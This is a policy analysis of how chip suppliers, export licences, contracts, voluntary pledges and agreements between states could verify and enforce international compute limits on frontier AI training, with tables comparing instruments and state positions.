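| Sealed modules and renewable licences | Needs research | Chip designers, their governments and, for new chips, Taiwan |
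| Satellite images | Koopmanschap and Barten: reliable above 10 megawatts | Nobody |
| Electricity records | Deployable now for large sites | Utilities and hosting states |
| Trade statistics | Deployable now | Customs authorities, including those of transit states |

Most of the methods Ansari considers essential for a treaty still need research, apart from inspections and some monitoring of chip factories. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods aren't ready, but think access can often replace technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, watch the chips and measure its cables could do much of what sealed modules might do later. An agreement could start with such inspections if both governments let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

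Koopmanschap and Barten are the most optimistic about chips that inspectors have already found. If inspectors still can't tell what a site is doing, its operator can cut the power, and inspectors can easily confirm that it is off. This would work technically, but their analysis leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty. A government would probably resist shutting down a data centre worth billions of dollars because foreign inspectors had doubts about it.

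### Secrets and remote shut-off

Developers and armed forces will object that inspections reveal secrets. Some checks, such as counting chips, timing signals or measuring network traffic, reveal very little. Repeating a training run reveals far more, because the inspector needs the code, data and weights. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. An agreement could reserve the intrusive checks for cases where the simpler ones find a problem, although a developer might then accuse its rivals of raising suspicions to see its code.

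Governments that import chips also fear that a foreign power could switch them off. Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's chips contain back doors, kill switches and spyware, which Nvidia denies, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. China has some reason to worry. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department was enough to cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, and renewable chip licences would give whoever issued them a similar power over hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI inspections, has no such power to shut down reactors.

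One answer is to build chips that can confirm their location but contain no means of shutting them down. Another is to require several governments to approve each licence decision, so that Washington could not act alone. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such a system in detail. China would also want to examine the designs and test finished chips, because a back door added at the factory could affect an entire production run. Publishing the designs would help but would not prove that the factory followed them.

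The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features would give hackers new ways to attack American chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, so a location check would require little change. This is fairly convincing for software that only measures delays, but it does not cover modules that can disable a chip, where a stolen key could do far more damage.

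### Older chips and smaller clusters

Chips already sold will lack any feature that designers add to new ones. If total compute keeps growing at its recent rate, today's chips will make up only about 9% of the total in two years, but even 1% of today's stock could perform 10²⁵ FLOP within two days. Owners could attach sealed modules to older chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, but someone would first have to find the chips. Until then, the best option is probably to gather them in a few sites under cameras and inspection, where their owners could keep using them over the network.

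Progress in AI research is harder to deal with, because each year developers need less compute to reach the same capability. A limit fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP will gradually allow more dangerous models, but a lower limit is harder to check. The treaty proposals described in a later section would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the lowest limit in a month, and satellites would probably miss them. Reaching the highest would take 100,000 H100s nearly ten months, at a site that would be hard to hide.

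Governments could slow this erosion by restricting some research on more efficient training, but they would then have to verify compliance with those restrictions too. Ansari proposes to keep adjusting the compute limit and eventually add tests of what models can do. These tests would cover models inspectors know about, but not one trained in secret on a small cluster.

The better hardware may also come too late. It depends on a few firms making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that sometime between 2032 and 2036 this concentration could weaken enough to end the opportunity. Ansari expects sealed modules to take 6 to 8 years to become widespread, which would be between 2032 and 2034 if work started now.

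## What can bind a supplier firm

Sealed modules, location checks and delivery records depend on suppliers that have little commercial reason to provide them. Four instruments could commit a supplier to providing them: a national law, a condition on an export licence, a term in a contract, and a voluntary pledge.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Against whom | How fast it can lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
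| National law | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Firms on the state's territory or selling there | Years for a statute, months for an agency rule |
| Licence condition | The licensing agency | The licence holder and others in the deal | As soon as the agency waives it |
| Contract term | The other party to the contract | The next firm in the chain | At renewal, or whenever both parties drop it |
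| Voluntary pledge | Usually nobody | The firms that signed | Whenever a signatory changes its mind |

A law that is only an agency rule can be short-lived. The US Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned its AI Diffusion Rule after four months. Contract terms can outlast a change of president, but a supplier can rewrite them whenever its commercial interests change.

### Conditions on named operators

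A state can use licence conditions to bind a foreign company that it could not easily regulate otherwise. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In return, both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

The United States now keeps a list of approved UAE entities. According to Legal 500, a supplier can send them advanced AI chips without a licence only if the ultimate recipient and every end user are on the list. Approval does not override the remote-access rule, so a listed operator with large Chinese customers may still need a licence for more chips.

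Like the list of approved chip designers, this list could support a shared safety limit, for instance if operators had to report large training runs and admit auditors to stay on it. Its effectiveness would depend largely on whether the agency was willing to remove operators, and the US government took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed after inspecting it.

### Passing a duty down the chain

Companies often use flow-down clauses, which require customers to impose the same terms on their own customers. Nvidia could, for example, forbid a cloud provider from hosting any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a certificate from an approved evaluator. The provider would put that condition in its contracts with developers, and each developer would forbid its users from doing whatever the evaluator had found dangerous.

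Nvidia sells its chips but only licenses much of the software that runs on them, so it keeps a legal relationship with customers after the sale. Its software licence agreement (Nvidia, 2026) requires customers to sign enforceable agreements with their own users that protect Nvidia at least as well as the licence does. Nvidia can audit a customer once a year, or more often after finding a violation. It can end the licence to comply with the law, or over a serious breach, usually after giving the customer 30 days to fix it. If a safety limit became law, Nvidia could cut off software to violators without renegotiating its contracts.

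The ethical terms that Nvidia passes down to its customers are weak. Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) prohibits only uses that are already illegal, such as illegal surveillance, and "encourages" customers to reduce other harms. The software licence also bars exports to anyone the customer knows, or has reason to know, will use the products to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A developer that trained a dangerous model without breaking any law would probably not violate either document. Nvidia can write stricter terms. Its terms for AI products (Nvidia, 2026) forbid customers to use the software for emotion recognition, even where local law allows it.

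Nvidia also collects little that would reveal a breach. Under the same product terms, companies that resell its software as a service must report which software is in use, how much and for how long, but only when Nvidia asks for this information to calculate its fees. Customers can switch off data collection in Nvidia's ready-made packages for running models. Nvidia's *Human Rights Policy* (2022) acknowledged that the company could not monitor how customers used its chips, but reserved the right to decline risky business. Its newer Fleet Intelligence tool can help show where a chip is but not what a customer is training on it.

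Nvidia does not publish its contracts for bulk chip orders. The nearest public equivalent, the *Terms of Sale* (2025) for its online marketplace, lets Nvidia refuse any order for any reason but does not oblige it to monitor where buyers are.

The next contract in the chain is between the cloud provider and the developer. The acceptable-use policy of Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2021), forbids customers to use its services, or let others use them, for illegal activity, terrorism or other serious harm. It does not mention training AI models. Under its customer agreement, AWS holds customers responsible for everything done through their accounts, including by contractors and end users. Its service terms let AWS ask for information to verify compliance, and it "may investigate" suspected violations, according to a copy of the policy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. AWS can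 choose not to make these checks. Microsoft and Google have similar acceptable-use policies.

The duty to behave lawfully extends to the final user, but regular checks barely go beyond the first customer. Nvidia audits a cloud provider partly to confirm that the provider has paid, and the provider has no duty to find out what a developer is training. Gigabyte's customer contracts barred resale to restricted destinations, but one of its racks still ended up in Shanghai.

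Even a supplier that discovered a breach might have little reason to sue. Courts usually base damages on the supplier's own losses, and the supplier may lose no money from a customer's dangerous training run. The supplier also normally has no contract with anyone beyond its direct customer. A useful safety clause would need to require audits, set a penalty in advance and give a regulator the right to enforce it. Legal pressure on the supplier can achieve some of this, as the US remote-access rule does for customer checks.

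### The Seoul commitments

The most international pledge so far is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, and most of the leading American developers. Nvidia joined later, along with two more Chinese developers.

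Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

About a dozen signatories of the Seoul pledge had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, some of them after the deadline. Zhipu had not published one. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body had the power to decide whether a company had crossed them. The pledge had a more lasting effect through a California law, passed in September 2025, that requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks. The law made part of the pledge legally binding, mostly on companies that had already accepted it.

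### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

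In the one-page document, the signatories wrote that companies should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reviewers' reports

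Nvidia is the only signatory whose main business is selling chips, and most of the others depend on its hardware. However, the four layers concern models, which Nvidia also makes. In June it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026). The accord calls for Nvidia to control its own models, but not to check what its customers do with its chips. Its signature may matter more later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A supplier at those meetings could offer to make the standards a condition of sale, or could resist anything that would reduce demand for chips.

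The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

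Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin finds nothing in the accord that legally compels a company to change its behaviour, and objects especially to the words "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. Other critics, quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, point out that the signatories defined neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls" and set no consequences for a breach.

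The accord's wording is a little firmer at the end, where the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That could matter legally because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive trade practice, as Aalok Mehta of CSIS explains in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The FTC would have an easier case against a company that had not hired an auditor by 31 December than against one with weak controls, since the accord does not define strong controls. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines, and he would have to act against companies the president has praised for signing.

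### Which suppliers have accepted a safety duty

Several suppliers have signed safety pledges, but almost always because they also develop models.

| Supplier | Safety duties accepted so far |
|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia and Google signed the Seoul commitments and the accord, for their own models; AMD signed neither |
| Foundries | TSMC checks orders for export control but has made no comparable safety pledge |
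| Memory makers | Samsung signed in Seoul as a model developer; SK Hynix and Micron did not sign |
| Clouds | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed in Seoul, and Google and Meta signed the accord; Oracle signed neither |
| Repositories | Hugging Face bans some harmful content but does not require capability tests |
| Data contractors | Scale AI signed voluntary White House commitments in 2023; most others have made no comparable pledge |

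None of these pledges requires a supplier to refuse a customer whose model has failed a safety test. TSMC and the memory makers, the suppliers with the most leverage over AI hardware, have promised the least.

### What a refusal would cost

Nvidia earns most of its revenue from data centres, so it has a reason to avoid limits on its customers. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips cost an average of about $34,000 each. At that price, Nvidia would give up about $3.4 billion in sales by refusing an order for 100,000 chips.

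The real loss could be much smaller while chips are scarce, because Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else. The refused customer might turn to AMD, but AMD needs the same packaging and memory, which are also in short supply. During a shortage, a refusal would therefore cost Nvidia the least money and be hardest for the customer to get around. Once supply caught up, Nvidia would lose the sale and AMD would probably gain it.

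A limit that reduced all customers' demand for chips would cost Nvidia far more. Nvidia's customers are under financial pressure. Martin cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025, and argues that developers will move money into safety only if it is as profitable as improving their models. The effect on chip suppliers would depend on the kind of limit. Safety research and testing also use compute, so a rule that made developers do more of both might cost Nvidia little, while a cap on training would reduce its sales.

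### When suppliers refuse together

If suppliers jointly refused to sell to a customer, none would have to fear losing the order to a rival, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Courts treat some agreements of this kind as illegal per se, which means they do not weigh the benefits. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, raises this risk for Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large companies received access to an advanced model that their rivals could not use.

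A dominant supplier can face antitrust liability even when it acts alone. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a monopolist that had stopped cooperating with a competitor. ProMarket warns that Nvidia might run a similar risk if it favoured companies it had invested in. A refusal to supply would probably be easier to defend if it were based on a published safety test that applied to every customer, especially if someone other than the supplier ran the test.

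In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss slowing down. FTC chair Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist thought the companies could already discuss safety without a waiver.

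Suppliers' antitrust risk depends heavily on what they discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy under which US authorities generally accept firms sharing technical information about cyber threats. The same reasoning might let chip suppliers warn each other about a suspected front company. It does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development, output or release dates. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the antitrust problem, and a joint decision to withhold chips would raise much the same concerns.

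Suppliers could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would give them some reassurance, but a refused customer could still sue, and the answer would not bind competition authorities in Seoul or Brussels. A law requiring each supplier to refuse untested customers would be legally safer, because the companies would not need to agree with one another. South Korea would have to pass such a law for Samsung and SK Hynix, and Taiwan for TSMC.

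## What supplier states and hosting states want

South Korea and Taiwan could each order their chip suppliers to refuse untested customers, but either would risk losing business and angering Washington if it acted alone. In autumn 2026, one group of governments stated in writing that it wanted cooperation on AI to protect the supply chain, while another wanted limits on the models.

### The San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control

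The San Francisco Declaration comes from Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals, energy and other inputs that AI needs. Ten of its members signed the declaration on 15 November 2026. In the text, which Tulsa Today printed in full, they promise to protect sensitive technologies from theft, illicit transfer and "hostile actors", and to protect infrastructure such as ports, power systems and data networks. They also want to coordinate against economic coercion.

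The declaration does not limit what anyone may train or release. The closest it comes to addressing safety is a phrase about technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could endanger the signatories. That phrase would presumably cover a terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen, but probably not a developer that followed every export rule and then lost control of its own model.

The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience, and discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The security group could write common rules for guarding weights and data centres, which a safety limit would also need. The US State Department announced a $250 million Pax Silica fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure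 AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had provided. The department also proposed spending up to $50 million on a system that would verify cargo cryptographically and flag risky shipments, starting in Panama. Inspectors could check a chip register against the system's records if the United States shared them.

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. Its signatories ask companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution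 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The Call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The Call also never mentions chips, exports or suppliers, so its signatories have asked for a safety limit without suggesting how the supply chain might help enforce it.

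*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. The table compares them with the declaration's first ten signatories.

| Signed | States and institutions |
|---|---|
| Both | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| San Francisco Declaration only | India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
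| Call for Control only | Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, European Commission |
| Neither, among states that matter to the supply chain | China, France, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan |

Both lists may have grown. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries backing the Call a day after its launch, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration in late November. It is unclear whether they did, but if so, the Netherlands and Germany would now be on both lists.

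The two camps also overlap more than the table suggests. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Finland and Norway, which led the Call, as members of Pax Silica. By August, 25 countries had signed the group's founding declaration, according to ITIF's *pax silica timeline* (2026). A government can easily join both efforts while neither requires it to do anything.

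A third document, the Paris Call of 9 November, is more specific about companies' duties. Developers promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and build ways to interrupt their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the government signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face also signed, but no chip supplier did. The French announcement mentioned no timetable or penalties.

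### The smallest groups that could close a link

A state's signature matters more if the state controls part of the supply chain. For this comparison, a link in the chain counts as closed if a group of states could together stop, or set conditions on, nearly all supply from outside China. Which links are closed depends on whether one considers the states where the factories are, the states where the companies are headquartered, or the legal reach of the United States.

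| Link | By location | By headquarters | By US legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Netherlands | United States |
| Advanced processors | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | South Korea, United States | United States |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Taiwan | United States |
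| Finished AI chips | Taiwan | United States | United States |
| Data centres | No small group, though most compute is in the United States | No small group, though American hyperscalers own most compute | United States, for new chips and American operators |

Memory best shows the difference between where suppliers are headquartered and where they manufacture. Micron is an American company but makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan. South Korea and the United States could together control the supply of HBM if limits applied to companies based on their headquarters, but South Korea would need Taiwan and Japan to join it if limits applied based on factory location.

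Taiwan has most of the capacity for making advanced processors, but a customer it refused could turn to Samsung in South Korea or to factories in the United States. Some of those US factories, in Arizona, belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Taiwan's position is stronger in packaging, because nearly all AI chips go there for this step, even when their processors were made in another country.

The last column reflects how far factories and toolmakers abroad rely on American technology. This reliance let the US government impose export controls without needing other countries to sign an agreement. The government has largely exempted Dutch and Japanese toolmakers so far, but Congress could end those exemptions.

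A shared safety limit must also bind American developers, and the US government's legal reach helps with that only if the government wants the limit. In principle, Taiwan could withhold chip packaging until an American developer had its model tested, and deliveries would start to fall within about two months. But Taiwan depends on American weapons and TSMC on American tools, so Taiwan would be unlikely to try this against the US government's wishes. The Netherlands and South Korea also rely on the United States for defence. More realistically, the supplier states can attach conditions to their help. South Korea, for example, could agree to open its memory makers' records if American data centres also admitted inspectors.

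Among the states in the table, only the Netherlands signed the Call at its launch. Germany, which supplies the mirrors and lasers for EUV machines, also signed, so the Call's supporters could stop production of these machines at two points. Stopping production would take years to affect chip supply. A cutoff at the packaging stage would affect it fastest, but packaging is in Taiwan, which signed neither document.

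These groups also leave out the chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. Covering them would require China's consent, because even a complete halt to foreign tools and maintenance would only reduce SMIC's output over time.

### Taiwan and the nuclear precedent

Taiwan attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Taiwan could not formally join the institution of UN member states that the Call's signatories propose. Its government lost its UN seat in 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative.

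The IAEA faced the same problem with Taiwan, which had research reactors, was planning nuclear power stations, and had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it left the UN. In December 1971, the agency signed a safeguards agreement with Taipei and Washington, days before its board recognised Beijing. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Beijing regarded Taipei's agreements as void, but the inspections continued. The IAEA describes its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental and reports its findings under the name "Taiwan, China".

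The United States was a party because it supplied Taiwan with nuclear fuel and technology and could withhold them. That leverage mattered because Taiwan was secretly working toward a bomb. Inspectors found irregularities in the 1970s, and the United States demanded changes. The programme ended only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected and the United States made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

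An AI institution could copy the legal form by signing an agreement with Taipei and a third government. TSMC would open its wafer and packaging records, and inspectors could count chips at the factory, without anyone having to settle Taiwan's status.

The United States would be a poor guarantor this time, because American developers buy most of the chips and would be the main subjects of the limit. The institution might need a group of guarantors, perhaps including Japan or the Netherlands. China's position would also make an agreement harder, since it was outside the IAEA until 1984 but a useful AI agreement would include it from the start. Beijing might object to any wording that made Taipei look like a government, and Taiwan would not let Chinese inspectors into its most advanced factories. Nuclear safeguards again offer a partial answer, since states can reject individual inspectors the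 IAEA proposes.

The World Trade Organization admits customs territories as well as states, and Taiwan joined on that basis in January 2002, a few weeks after China. An AI agreement with a similar clause would give Taiwan a vote on rules that its factories would have to apply. Beijing accepted that arrangement when it badly wanted to join the organisation itself, and it may be less eager to join an AI agreement.

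Many Taiwanese see the world's dependence on their chip factories as a reason for other countries to defend the island. An agreement on shared safety limits could strengthen that reason by giving the factories an official role in AI safety, or weaken it by cutting demand for advanced chips or giving outsiders detailed knowledge of TSMC's processes.

### The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all sell a great deal to China and face American pressure to sell less, but they reacted differently to the documents of 2026.

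The Dutch were slow to join Pax Silica. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that they attended the first summit but did not sign its declaration. In March 2026, just after EU member states had refused to let the European Commission open talks, Helberg toured Europe to press the EU to join, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). The EU was then reviewing its dependence on American technology. By June, The National listed both the EU and the Netherlands as members.

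The Dutch government signed the Call and the Paris Call with no such delay. It evidently finds safety rules easier to accept than an American-led supply pact. A safety limit might also cost ASML less. The MATCH Act would stop ASML from servicing some Chinese factories whatever their owners did, while under a shared limit, a factory could keep its maintenance contract as long as it reported what it made. Keeping those contracts would be worth a lot to ASML, given how much it sells in China, but would also leave China with more chipmaking capacity than Washington wants it to have.

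Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration and joined the Paris meeting, but NTV does not list it among the signatories. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi favoured closer exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways. That fits Japan's 2025 AI law, which has no penalties. Japan might therefore agree to common tests well before compulsory ones.

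South Korea already has part of a safety limit in its AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026 and imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The country's absence from the Call is therefore weak evidence that it opposes such rules. Korea's memory makers are more exposed to both the United States and China than ASML is. Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China and need American permission to equip them. They also fear cheap Chinese memory, and KBS World notes that Pax Silica's founding members promised to protect investment from dumping and overproduction. South Korea therefore has a commercial reason, unrelated to safety, to stay in the American group.

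A safety condition on HBM would require South Korea to accept some risk to its most profitable export. The risk would be smaller if the condition applied to all buyers. If it applied only to Chinese buyers, China could retaliate against Korean factories on its territory, and CXMT would gain customers. If it also applied to American buyers, Korea would have to justify it to Washington as well, but its two HBM makers would lose little business as long as Micron had to follow the same rule.

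### States that want chips and investment

Hosting states mostly want data centres, the jobs and money they bring, and some assurance that chips and models will keep arriving. They have shown some willingness to accept safety conditions in return.

Singapore signed both documents. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that AI's risks cross borders and that effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Singapore also wants to use both American and Chinese technology. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that Wong met Chinese leaders days after his government signed the San Francisco Declaration and praised practical AI cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. Australia, which also signed both documents, agreed to an AI safety dialogue with Beijing the same week.

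Malaysia has kept its distance from the American group. The Standard lists it among the 37 members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Malaysia also seizes smuggled servers for the United States and is introducing disclosure rules for data centres. Its position is understandable because American companies build many of its data centres and Chinese companies rent many of the chips. A safety limit that treated American and Chinese companies alike would suit Malaysia better than one that made it choose between them.

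India signed the San Francisco Declaration but not the Call. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some Indian observers see Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Joining it makes India an insider, although India has little control over those chokepoints. Saudi Arabia signed neither document at first. The Saudi company Humain has already accepted American security and reporting conditions in exchange for chips, so Saudi Arabia may see little need for a wider agreement.

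The fear of losing access grew in June 2026, when the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the partners could be countries or companies and that one purpose was stronger cyberdefence against rivals such as China. As the leaders discussed it, trust depended on a country's alliances, but the scheme could carry a safety condition if partners had to report incidents or admit evaluators.

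Europe's other response has been to build its own supply. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that ASML and Mistral agreed on 3 December 2026 to develop European computing capacity as part of a Franco-Dutch initiative. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen justified such investment by citing restrictions that both the United States and China had imposed in the past year.

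### From country tiers to special terms

Hosting states have good reason to doubt that American terms will last. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were in the top tier and could import AI chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could get almost none.

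Most countries were in the middle tier, including Singapore, Malaysia, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and seventeen EU members, among them Poland and Greece. Each country could import chips equivalent to a total of about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and companies that met American security standards could apply for much larger allowances.

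The cap would have done little for safety. 50,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a very capable model within its allowance, and the cap would not have limited how many such models a top-tier country could train.

After abandoning the rule, the Trump administration began negotiating with individual countries. The table compares the states' tiers with their treatment after the November 2026 rule.

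| State | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Free import | No licence needed on grounds of destination |
| India | Capped | No licence needed on grounds of destination |
| Singapore, Malaysia | Capped | Licence needed, except for users with a US headquarters or parent |
| Saudi Arabia | Capped | Licence needed and normally granted |
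| United Arab Emirates | Capped | Licence normally granted; none needed among approved companies |
| China | Almost nothing | Normally refused, with case-by-case review of some weaker chips |

The United Arab Emirates gained the most. It was a middle-tier country in January 2025. Its company G42 received a chip licence that November, and in July 2026 the United States let approved companies in the Emirates trade chips among themselves without licences. The Emirates had accepted security and reporting conditions and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Other hosts might reasonably conclude that promising investment will get them better treatment than committing to safety.

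Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later, Singaporean companies needed licences for chips they could previously buy freely, and Singapore's membership of Pax Silica did not exempt them.

A host that agreed to admit inspectors or test models would want a firmer assurance, such as a promise that its chip supply would stop only if it broke the limit and that Washington could not decide this alone. Otherwise, the host might give up secrets and business and still lose its chips after the next change of policy. The United States may be reluctant to give up its power to cut off supply on its own, which it has used freely.

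### Competition among hosts

If Malaysia required a safety certificate for every large training run and Thailand did not, some developers would train in Thailand instead. Malaysia would prefer a rule that covered both countries, but neither would want to adopt it first. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which compete to become the Gulf's main AI hub, are in a similar position.

Suppliers could remove much of the problem, because all these hosts need the same chips. The November rule put Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand under the same licence requirement on the same day. If the United States attached a testing duty to each licence, none of the four could undercut the others by dropping it. But the exemption for American operators would have to end, or a developer could avoid the duty by renting from an exempt operator.

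Unequal access to compute causes a different kind of resistance. A high compute threshold would not currently restrict countries without a large cluster, because nobody there could reach it. Their governments may still fear that a temporary lead will become permanent if new entrants have to pass tests that the leaders helped design. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, which asked that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. WAICO appeals to the same concern with the slogan "AI for All".

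A compute threshold would be easier to accept than a quota, because it lets any country buy chips and requires only that the largest runs meet a standard. The countries with the most compute could also offer some of it to those that joined, perhaps with priority for safety testing and research. The United States and its companies would have to give something up to do this, and the San Francisco Declaration contains no such offer.

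### China, the United States and the suspicion of rivalry

Beijing objected to the San Francisco Declaration within a day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and opposed "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The declaration does not name China, and when Pax Silica began, the State Department said it did not aim to isolate any country, according to VOA. But the American rule against Chinese companies' remote use of chips came out at almost the same time as the declaration, so Chinese officials had little reason to treat the two as separate.

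This suspicion could damage a real safety limit. If the same officials, licences and inspectors handled both safety limits and export controls, China would have grounds to see a request for training records as intelligence gathering. Samsung or ASML might also be unable to tell Chinese customers honestly that a new condition was only about safety. Separating the two would mean applying the condition to American customers first or at the same time, and withholding inspection data from the offices that enforce export controls.

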